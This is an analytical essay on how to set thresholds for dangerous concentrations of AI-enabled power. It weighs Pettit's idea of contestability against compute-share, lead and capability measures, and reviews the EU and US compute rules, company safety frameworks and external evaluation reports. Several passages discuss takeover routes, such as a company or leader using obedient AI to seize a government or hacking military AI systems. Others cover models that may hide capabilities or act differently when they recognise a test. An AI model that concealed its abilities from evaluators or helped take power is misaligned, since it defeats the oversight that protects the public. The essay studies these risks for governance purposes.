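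Suppose Birch, the company able to disable an army, has an honest founder who has promised never to attack anyone, but nobody could stop the company if it attacked. On Pettit's account, Birch already dominates the country. Stead and Hobbs write that for power from AI to cause harm, it must "actually be exercised" in a way that disempowers others. Birch has met their first condition but not this second one.

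This disagreement determines whether an actor can cross a threshold before it has abused anyone. On Pettit's view it can. A regulator that waited for Birch to use its power might be among the first to lose. Stead and Hobbs define the disaster without specifying when to act, but they don't recommend waiting. They want to find ways to intervene in all three parts, including the acquisition of power.

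Regulators can still disagree about the grounds for acting. A regulator who agrees with Pettit can tell Birch that its power already wrongs people, and that the founder's promise is no defence because only outside checks reduce domination. A regulator who agrees with Stead and Hobbs has to show a risk of future harm, so the founder's good record counts in Birch's favour. It may not count for much, since even a 2% chance each year that Birch abuses its power would mean a 33% chance that it does so at least once in twenty years.

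Some critics think "domination" is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. Pettit replies that this risk may fall if a master becomes either kinder or weaker, but people become freer only if he becomes weaker. Whoever is right about freedom, Pettit's approach is more practical for a threshold, because an inspector can more easily find out whether a court could shut down Birch's data centres than predict what its founder or next owner would do.

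### When everyone could dominate everyone

A common objection to Pettit is that his idea of domination covers too much. A strong man could beat up most of his neighbours, and any group of people could in principle gang up on anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination", because a wrong that everyone suffers all the time is hardly worth complaining about. In the example of 100 people with equal wealth, any 51 could exclude the rest, so everyone would seem to be dominated by countless possible groups.

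One answer is to count only what people can do without much risk of punishment, which excludes the strong man if the police do their job. For groups, the political theorist Frank Lovett distinguishes a merely possible team from a "latent" one, whose members have worked out how to act together or are about to. A professor has little to fear from students who could all rise up, because none of them has reason to expect the others to join. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant has reason to worry, because each diner can count on the others and the staff to help throw him out.

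This distinction also helps decide when a share threshold should add up the holdings of several actors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a large combined share, but that alone does not make them one actor. They would be closer to one if each could rely on the others to cut off the same customer.

Equal power raises a harder problem. If two gunslingers are exactly matched, whoever draws first can kill the other. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae thinks they depend on each other's will without dominating each other, because a complaint about domination is a complaint about unequal status. MacRae explains in *Does domination require unequal power?* that many philosophers define domination as unconstrained power but also assume that it involves inequality. Absolute and relative thresholds differ on much the same point, whether power has to be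 unequal to be dangerous. A contestability test doesn't need to settle what domination means, because two equally powerful gunslingers are both dangerous if neither can reliably stop the other from shooting.

### Finding out in time

Once nobody can stop an actor, people can do little about it even if they notice, and they may not notice. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where parties increasingly choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by technology companies. Whoever offers the best handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People go along with this because they are getting richer.

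Regular drills could reveal a loss of contestability earlier. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) recommends "fire drills" to maintain the human skills a society would need if its AI failed. A government could test contestability in a similar way by running part of its army on a rival's AI for a week every year, or by ordering a company to make a small change and timing how long it takes. If that time grew from two weeks to three months, contestability would be falling even though the company still obeyed every order.

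The paper also suggests watching for general signs that a system is near a tipping point, such as slower recovery from small shocks. By its own account, the evidence supports its estimates of how fast skills decay but not yet its prediction of a critical threshold. Drills are useful even if there is no such threshold, so they are the safer recommendation.

How early a correction must begin depends on how long it takes and how fast the actor's capability grows. If a correction takes R months and capability doubles every D months, the actor becomes 2^(R/D) times as capable before the correction takes effect. Suppose nobody can stop an actor whose capability has reached 100, and a correction takes six months. The authorities have to start by the time capability reaches about 71 if it doubles every year, but about 1.6 if it doubles every month. They could also make the actor hold back new systems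 until safeguards are ready, an option *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* mentions when it discusses such delays.

A company planning to seize power would cooperate with drills until it no longer had to, so a drill in which it obeys an order shows only that it obeyed that time. The best drills don't rely on the company's cooperation. For example, the army could switch to a rival's AI to show that it can manage without the company.

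### Measuring the ability to resist

Unlike compute, contestability has no natural unit. It is easy to check whether a legal right exists, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that using one often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many people lack. Officials who review an AI's decisions can also lack what they need. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, the reviewer's approval is largely a formality.

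Even a successful challenge can be hard to interpret. In 2012 twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. Rost notes that the Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among member governments and did not accept the parliaments' objection. Counting this case as a successful challenge could therefore overstate the parliaments' power.

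A rough measure is still possible. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six questions. One covers software that estimates how likely defendants in American courts are to reoffend. Rost rates the ability to correct this software as adequate, because courts have restricted its use and several jurisdictions have withdrawn such tools. He rates defendants' ability to challenge it as strained, because they can't inspect the algorithm that contributes to their sentences.

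All 36 ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost accepts that another analyst could disagree about the borderline ones. V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, reduces this problem by collecting expert ratings on hundreds of indicators and estimating how much the experts disagree. Ratings of contestability would still never be as exact as a count of chips, but that seems acceptable, since knowing someone's exact share of compute does little to help us judge whether anyone could stop them.

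Pettit's simpler test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An assessor could apply a similar test to how regulators, journalists and large customers behave towards a company. If they stop criticising it while there is still plenty to criticise, the company may already be beyond their control.

### Who has to be able to resist

Suppose AI makes a government strong enough to overrule any company in the country. Every company is then contestable, but ordinary people may have lost control of the government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between different parties' control. Voters control a government by threatening to remove it, and a government can gain control at their expense, for instance by restricting speech. A dictatorship would therefore pass a contestability test that checked only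 whether somebody could stop each company.

Pettit argues that any state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them, so he wants citizens to have an equal share in controlling it. Courts, the press and protest let them challenge what the government does (correction), and elections let them replace it (removal). The rule of law and the separation of powers also limit what officials can do, which keeps the government weak enough for challenges and elections to work.

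For a danger threshold, this means applying the test again to whoever resists. A government should count as a check on Birch only if courts and voters can still check the government. The test doesn't have to be repeated forever, because checks can form a circle. A government can shut down a company, a court can overrule the government, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature.

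A contestability threshold usually covers only people within a country's borders. American voters can remove the US president, but Kenyans can't, even if American AI changes their lives. Pettit's account of free societies mostly leaves international questions aside. A threshold that protected Kenyans too would require other governments to be able to resist the United States, so the American lead in AI would matter a great deal. Anyone setting a contestability threshold therefore has to specify whom it protects, just as anyone setting an absolute threshold has to specify an opponent.

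### Four actors and four rules

A regulator could try to approximate contestability by combining the two simpler measures. The figures below describe four invented companies, including new versions of Alder and Birch, each in a separate world. The chance of defeating an army is again a/(a + d), where a is the company's strength and d is the army's. The army has a strength of 10, and rival AI companies may add to it.

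| Company | Share of the world's AI | Company's strength | Strength that rivals lend the army | Chance against the army alone | Chance against the army and its helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Birch | 5% | 30 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Elm | 50% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 82% |
| Fir | 5% | 30 | 110 | 75% | 20% |

Suppose a company is dangerous when it has more than a 50% chance of winning against everyone who would resist it. Birch and Elm are then dangerous, and Alder and Fir are not. The regulator uses a share threshold of 30% and a capability threshold of a 50% chance of winning against the army alone.

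| Rule | Companies over the line | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share alone | Alder, Elm | Birch | Alder |
| Capability alone | Birch, Elm, Fir | None | Fir |
| Either | All four | None | Alder, Fir |
| Both | Elm | Birch | None |

Requiring both raises no false alarms, which appeals to anyone who worries about punishing successful companies. But it misses Birch, and a country could lose its independence as a result, whereas a false alarm about Fir might lead to some unnecessary audits. Using capability alone works best here. Under a stricter standard of danger, such as a 10% chance of success, Fir would also count as dangerous and capability alone would make no mistakes.

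Birch and Fir have the same share and the same chance against the army alone, so no rule based on those two measures can tell them apart. They differ because Fir's rivals would help the army. If the rivals changed their minds, Fir would become as dangerous as Birch without acquiring any more chips. If h is the probability that they help, Fir's overall chance of success is 0.20h + 0.75(1 − h), which exceeds 50% when h is below about 45%. Pettit would add that people who rely on the rivals' goodwill are still subject to another party's will, the rivals' instead of Fir's. Fir is safely contestable only if the rivals have an enforceable duty to help.

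A regulator could therefore use the "either" rule to decide whom to examine, and a contestability test to decide whom to restrain. In this example, it would examine all four companies and restrain two. It would also have reason to re-examine Alder later, since a company with 60% of the world's AI could become dangerous as AI improves.

This procedure would still miss the president from the earlier example, whose robot soldiers obey him personally. His country has only 1% of the world's AI, and he doesn't need to defeat his own army. To include him, the capability threshold needs a second named opponent, such as a court that orders him to leave office.

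## What current rules measure and what each definition would require

The main AI thresholds of late 2026 apply to models, not to the people who command them, so a president whose robot soldiers obey him personally could not cross any of them. Most of these thresholds aim to prevent accidents and misuse.

| Threshold | What it measures | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent capabilities | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
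| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | What a model can do in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research | The companies write and revise them |
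| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and a list of "precursor" traits | Introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, not law |

### Compute lines in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The threshold was unchanged as of late July 2026, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

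The Act's numerical threshold is a proxy for a relative measure. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they reflect "the state of the art". A model could therefore stop counting as high-impact because better models had appeared, even if it was no safer.

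*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

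Whether the Commission should raise or lower its 10^25 compute threshold depends on whether the threshold is meant to track the frontier or a fixed level of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that the training compute used by frontier developers grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. To keep the threshold as far from the frontier as it was in 2023, the Commission would have to raise it 69-fold over three years, to about 7 × 10^26. Holding it at the same level of capability would instead mean lowering it 22-fold, to about 5 × 10^23, because that much compute now produces what 10^25 did in 2023.

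The relative reading therefore supports France and Germany, as does the phrase "state of the art." The absolute reading does not require a compute threshold as low as 5 × 10^23, since few people now fear models from 2023. But once a regulator has picked a dangerous level of capability, the compute threshold for it has to fall every year.

Both American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version of the act also required that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

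The $500 million revenue threshold is the closest any of these laws comes to measuring an actor. It is a poor measure of power, because a company that kept its best AI to itself might sell very little. Government programmes have no revenue, and the EU's Act does not apply to the systems that would matter most in a coup, those built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

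Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the law as targeting catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

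A closely supervised AI that obediently helped its owner seize a government would probably do none of these things. The definition treats human control as a safeguard, which makes sense for accidents and runaway systems, but in a coup the danger comes from the owner's control over the AI.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Both state laws largely let companies choose their own capability thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must publish frameworks that explain their approach to "catastrophic risk" thresholds, so they have to disclose the ones they choose.

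OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers similar areas and adds manipulation, meaning AI that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Almost all of these are absolute thresholds for models, defined by a harmful ability regardless of how many other companies have it.

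The thresholds for AI research come closest to measuring an actor's power, because AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one. OpenAI's Critical level includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind has a level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. If one company reached such a level months before anyone else, that would be a strong warning by either measure. But the frameworks mainly require security and safeguards on the model, which would still leave the company's own executives with full use of it.

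A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company has good reason to update a threshold that turns out to be vague or badly placed, but an outside observer still has to find out whether it made the change because it learned something or because its models were about to cross the threshold.

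The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is absolute in a stricter sense. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with the listed precursor traits. An article in the magazine *Reason* in November 2026 argued that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Because the ban would apply equally to the leader and to the smallest laboratory, it would require a reliable test for the traits but no figures for anyone's share.

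### Commitments that depend on rivals

The company frameworks include relative terms as exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly disclose the adjustment. Google DeepMind has warned in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy had a comparable clause, on the reasoning that its own AI would add little risk if a rival had already created the danger.

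That reasoning works for some dangers. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions makes little difference. The reasoning works badly when each company's risk is independent of the others. If ten companies each run a separate 5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 40%. The tenth company adds only 3.2 percentage points to that total, so it can truthfully call its own contribution small.

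Anthropic went further in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the new version of its safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

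*TIME* reported that, under its new policy, Anthropic still promised a delay if its leaders considered the company the leader of the AI race and also considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This combines a threshold based on lead with an absolute one, like the "both" rule in the previous section. It would not apply to a company in second place, however dangerous its models were. The company must also judge its own position, which can be hard when a lead on the Epoch index may last only about a week.

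People who fear concentrated power see a large lead as a threat, while people who run AI companies think the same lead gives them time for safety work. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Both groups could be right about the same company, if it used its lead to make its AI safe and was then too strong for anyone to stop.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

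American export policy has changed its relative target. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. The government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China the following month.

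Suppose the best American chip doubles in performance every two years, and in 2022 China may buy chips half as good as the best. Under the old approach, the permitted level doubles too, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the government instead keeps the limit at its 2022 level, the ratio reaches 8 to 1 by 2026. A limit in absolute units can therefore serve a relative goal, because the American lead grows without any new decision.

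A January 2026 rule included a relative limit. It allowed approved Chinese customers to buy some stronger chips, but *Reuters* reported that it capped the quantity at half of what American customers bought. At the cap, Chinese buyers would get a third of the two countries' combined purchases. The limit applies only to purchases of particular chips and leaves out everything a country already owns or makes for itself.

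"As large as possible" is a goal rather than a threshold because it doesn't specify when the lead is sufficient or excessive. A foreign government that uses a lead threshold would count the policy's success as a growing danger. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war. They also explain why promises would reassure rivals less than a smaller lead would. A government that means its promise today could change its mind once it has overwhelming power, or voters could replace it with one that never made the promise.

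### Counting compute

To apply a share threshold to compute, a regulator needs to know who owns the chips, who uses them and for what. Ownership is the easiest to establish because chips and data centres are physical. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper on how far countries control their own AI, builds its measures up from the cabinets that hold the chips and the data centres that hold the cabinets. Clancy and Naugle expect these units to change little as the chips inside improve. They also stress that chips need electricity and water, so a country can own more chips than it can run.

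Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 300,000 of them need up to 210 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 175,000 American homes use on average. A regulator could compare chip sales with power bills and look into the differences. That would reveal a secret data centre of that size, but not a company that rents a few thousand chips from each of fifty hosts.

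Chip suppliers have the best records of who holds compute. Nvidia, for example, knows who buys its chips. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Nvidia signed September's White House accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. But the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A register of who holds how much compute would require a separate measure.

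A register would also be useless if shares were calculated from the wrong total. Clancy and Naugle propose to measure a country's AI sovereignty as the computing power it controls independently, divided by all the computing power it uses. This measure, which they present as provisional, is a sensible way to judge dependence on foreigners, but it would give absurd results as a danger threshold. A country that owns all 100 units of compute it uses scores 100%, while a country that owns 10,000 of the 20,000 units it uses scores 50%, despite owning a hundred times as much.

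Their other proposals avoid part of this problem. They would count a country's frontier models by generation, much as an air force counts its aircraft, because a few new fighter jets can beat a larger number of old ones. A regulator would therefore learn more from a country's share of the newest generation than from its share of all models ever built. But that share would still count a model the same whether the country can run it on a thousand chips or a million.

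### Models that nobody outside can see

Hidden models are a more serious problem for any measure of share or lead, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it runs. According to Anthropic's August report, the company's most capable model as of 15 July 2026 was an internal one, "Model 2", which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5, its best released model. Anyone who compared companies by their public models would have slightly underestimated Anthropic.

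Disclosure helped here, but the report was published a month after the date it covered. That delay matters little at the usual pace of progress, but if capability doubled every month, the company would have been twice as capable by the time anyone read the report. California's law also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a state emergency services office. These summaries address that risk rather than how far ahead the company is.

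Measuring a lead also requires information from every company that might be ahead, as of the same date. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one four-week period might get out of control. The same arrangement could be used to compare the companies' best internal models, provided that xAI and the leading Chinese developers also took part, which seems much less likely.

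Companies have a strong reason to resist disclosing evidence about a lead, because the best evidence is often information that would help rivals to close it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, but then the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusion.

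### Tests that understate ability

An absolute threshold needs different evidence, starting with tests of what an actor's AI can do. These tests increasingly lack questions hard enough to find a model's limits. METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with progress at roughly the usual pace. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have also reached their ceiling. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these abilities were getting harder to measure as they grew.

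Passing nearly every task in a test sets only a lower bound on a model's capability. Even a model that fails all 38 tasks in a representative sample could have a true success rate as high as 7.6% on such tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators often have to rely on information from the company itself. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. This approach is reasonable when the company is cooperative, but it would be a poor way to investigate a company that was planning a coup.

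A model may also hide what it can do. Anthropic's report acknowledges as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not fix the problem. Evaluators can compare test results with records of real use, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested, but most of those records are available only to the company.

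An accurate test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a test for misaligned behaviour. Let ε be the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, and suppose the harm from each case grows by a factor r every year because the models become more powerful. Expected harm after t years is ε × r^t. If the rate of misbehaviour halves each year while the harm per case triples, a regulator who watched only the rate would see it fall from 1% to 0.03% over five years, even though expected harm had become 7.6 times as large.

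### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

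The low-risk conclusion is temporary because it rests on the models' limited capability, which the company is working to improve. The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Limited capability matters even more for the risk from an actor's power than for the risk from misalignment. Good alignment and strong safeguards protect the public from an AI that acts against its owner's wishes, but not from the owner, who decides what to align the AI with and can switch the safeguards off. Of the three reasons for low risk, only limited capability counts if the danger is that the leaders of Anthropic, or of any other company, might misuse their own AI.

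The case for limited capability has weakened during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. METR itself relied partly on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

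An evaluator with unusually good access therefore could not say for certain which side of the line the company had been on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, suggests this is because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. She worries that talk of auditing and verification has outpaced the science. The science of measuring whether a company could defeat a state is even newer, and no company has published a threshold for that capability.

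### Exercises against defences that change

An absolute threshold is defined in terms of a specific opponent, so testing the AI alone would not be enough. A government would have to run exercises in which a team using the company's best model attacks realistic copies of military networks, payment systems or a regulator's records. Militaries already hold similar exercises against human attackers. The government would have to keep the results secret, because a list of the attacks that worked would show others how to carry them out.

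An exercise result also needs an expiry date, because the defences change after the exercise, often as a result of it. If the army fixes every weakness the team found, the true chance of success falls below the measured one within weeks. If the company then releases a better model, the true chance rises again.

The formula a/(a + d) from earlier sections gives a rough estimate of how long an exercise's result stays valid. The attacker's odds of success are a/d, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. To reach a 50% threshold, the attacker has to become nine times as strong relative to the defence, which takes log2(9), or about 3.2, doublings of a/d. If that ratio doubles every six months, the result stays valid for about 19 months and a yearly exercise is enough. If it doubles every month, the attacker crosses the threshold in a little over three months, before the next yearly exercise.

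The government also needs records of how its own armed forces and agencies use AI. In 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but those amounts are little help in judging danger. A useful record would state, for each system, whose orders it obeys, who can change its instructions or install a new version, and what it did when a tester gave it an illegal order. It should also show which systems share a model and would fail together, because 80,000 Hours includes hacking among the routes to a coup: an actor far ahead in cyber offence could disable many military AI systems at once or turn them on the government.

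The reliability of records like these depends on whoever keeps them. A head of state who was building a personally loyal army would control the defence ministry that compiled the list, so a legislature or court would need its own copy and its own inspectors with the right to test systems without warning.

### When one measure's remedy is the other's danger

Spreading AI more widely is the remedy if danger comes from a large share or lead, but if danger comes from what an actor could do, the remedy is often to keep the ability from spreading. Many policies therefore look good under one measure and bad under the other.

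| Policy | Effect on the leader's share or lead | Effect on how many actors have dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of the best models | Shrinks the lead | Raises the number |
| Protect models and research secrets from theft | Preserves the lead | Lowers the number |
| Merge the leading projects for security | Increases the share | Lowers the number |
| Publish detailed evidence about internal progress | May help rivals catch up | May raise the number |

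Anthropic's redactions fall under the last of these. Publishing the redacted evidence could help Anthropic's rivals. Someone who fears that Anthropic will get too far ahead could see that as a benefit, while someone who fears that too many companies will soon have dangerous AI would agree with Anthropic and keep the evidence confidential.

Restriction also gets harder over time if an ability has a ceiling, because developers with small budgets eventually reach it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* observes that regulators might then need many actors to comply, or might have to enforce the rules through hardware, which would take new technology and a great deal of political will. Wider access is hard to reverse, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

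### Selling the models a company uses itself

Cotra has proposed that AI companies should have to sell any model they use internally. The rule is meant to prevent hidden leads, since the public could buy whatever the company was using. But enforcing it would require an outside party to find every internal model, which is the hardest part of measuring a lead.

If strength is capability times compute, and capability doubles every month, a company with a three-month lead has an 89% chance of beating an army that has equal compute and uses the nearest rival's model. After the sale, both use the same model and the company's chance falls to 50%. But if the company has a hundred times as much compute as the army, its chance falls only from 99.9% to 99%. The rule therefore works well against an actor whose advantage is a better model, but hardly at all against one whose advantage is a larger share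 of compute.

A company could also obey the rule but defeat its purpose by setting a price that nobody would pay, or by selling so little capacity that customers had to wait for months. The law would therefore need to regulate price and quantity as well. It would also have to define "use", because a developer may train and try out many versions of a model before settling on one. If capability doubled every month, even a 30-day grace period for testing would let the company stay twice as capable as its customers.

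The rule looks much worse under an absolute threshold. If Anthropic had been required to sell Mythos Preview to anyone, attackers could have bought it on the same day as the organisations that used it to strengthen their defences. Safeguards on the sold version could block some requests, but customers would then have a weaker tool than the company, which would partly restore the gap the rule was supposed to close.

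Whether selling a model reduces the total danger can depend on the number of buyers. Suppose a company with exclusive use of a model has a 1% chance each year of using it to seize power, and selling the model reduces this to 0.2%. Suppose also that each buyer has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for an attack equally bad. The sale then reduces the total danger if there are fewer than about 8,000 buyers, or about 80,000 if a seizure of power would be ten times as bad as an attack. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why selling to a few thousand vetted buyers could be wise when selling to ten million people would not be. The number of buyers hardly matters if the model has no dangerous abilities.

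The rule might also speed up the race. Rivals could buy the leader's model, train their own models on its answers and use it in their research, so the rule could produce the close competition that Cotra wanted to avoid. But a company that had to sell whatever it used might decide not to use a dangerous model, which would slow its internal progress. One of her readers asked whether it would be better to prevent AI from matching human researchers. Such a ban would avoid the choice between sharing and restricting that AI, at least while it lasted.

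A narrower version would avoid the worst of the conflict. The company would have to supply its best internal model, with enough compute to run it, only to those who might need to resist the company, such as the army, auditors and the courts' technical experts. Other customers would get a version without the most dangerous abilities. This would give defenders access while adding few potential attackers, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a legitimate defender. If the head of government alone decided, he could include the army and leave out the courts, the legislature and the opposition.
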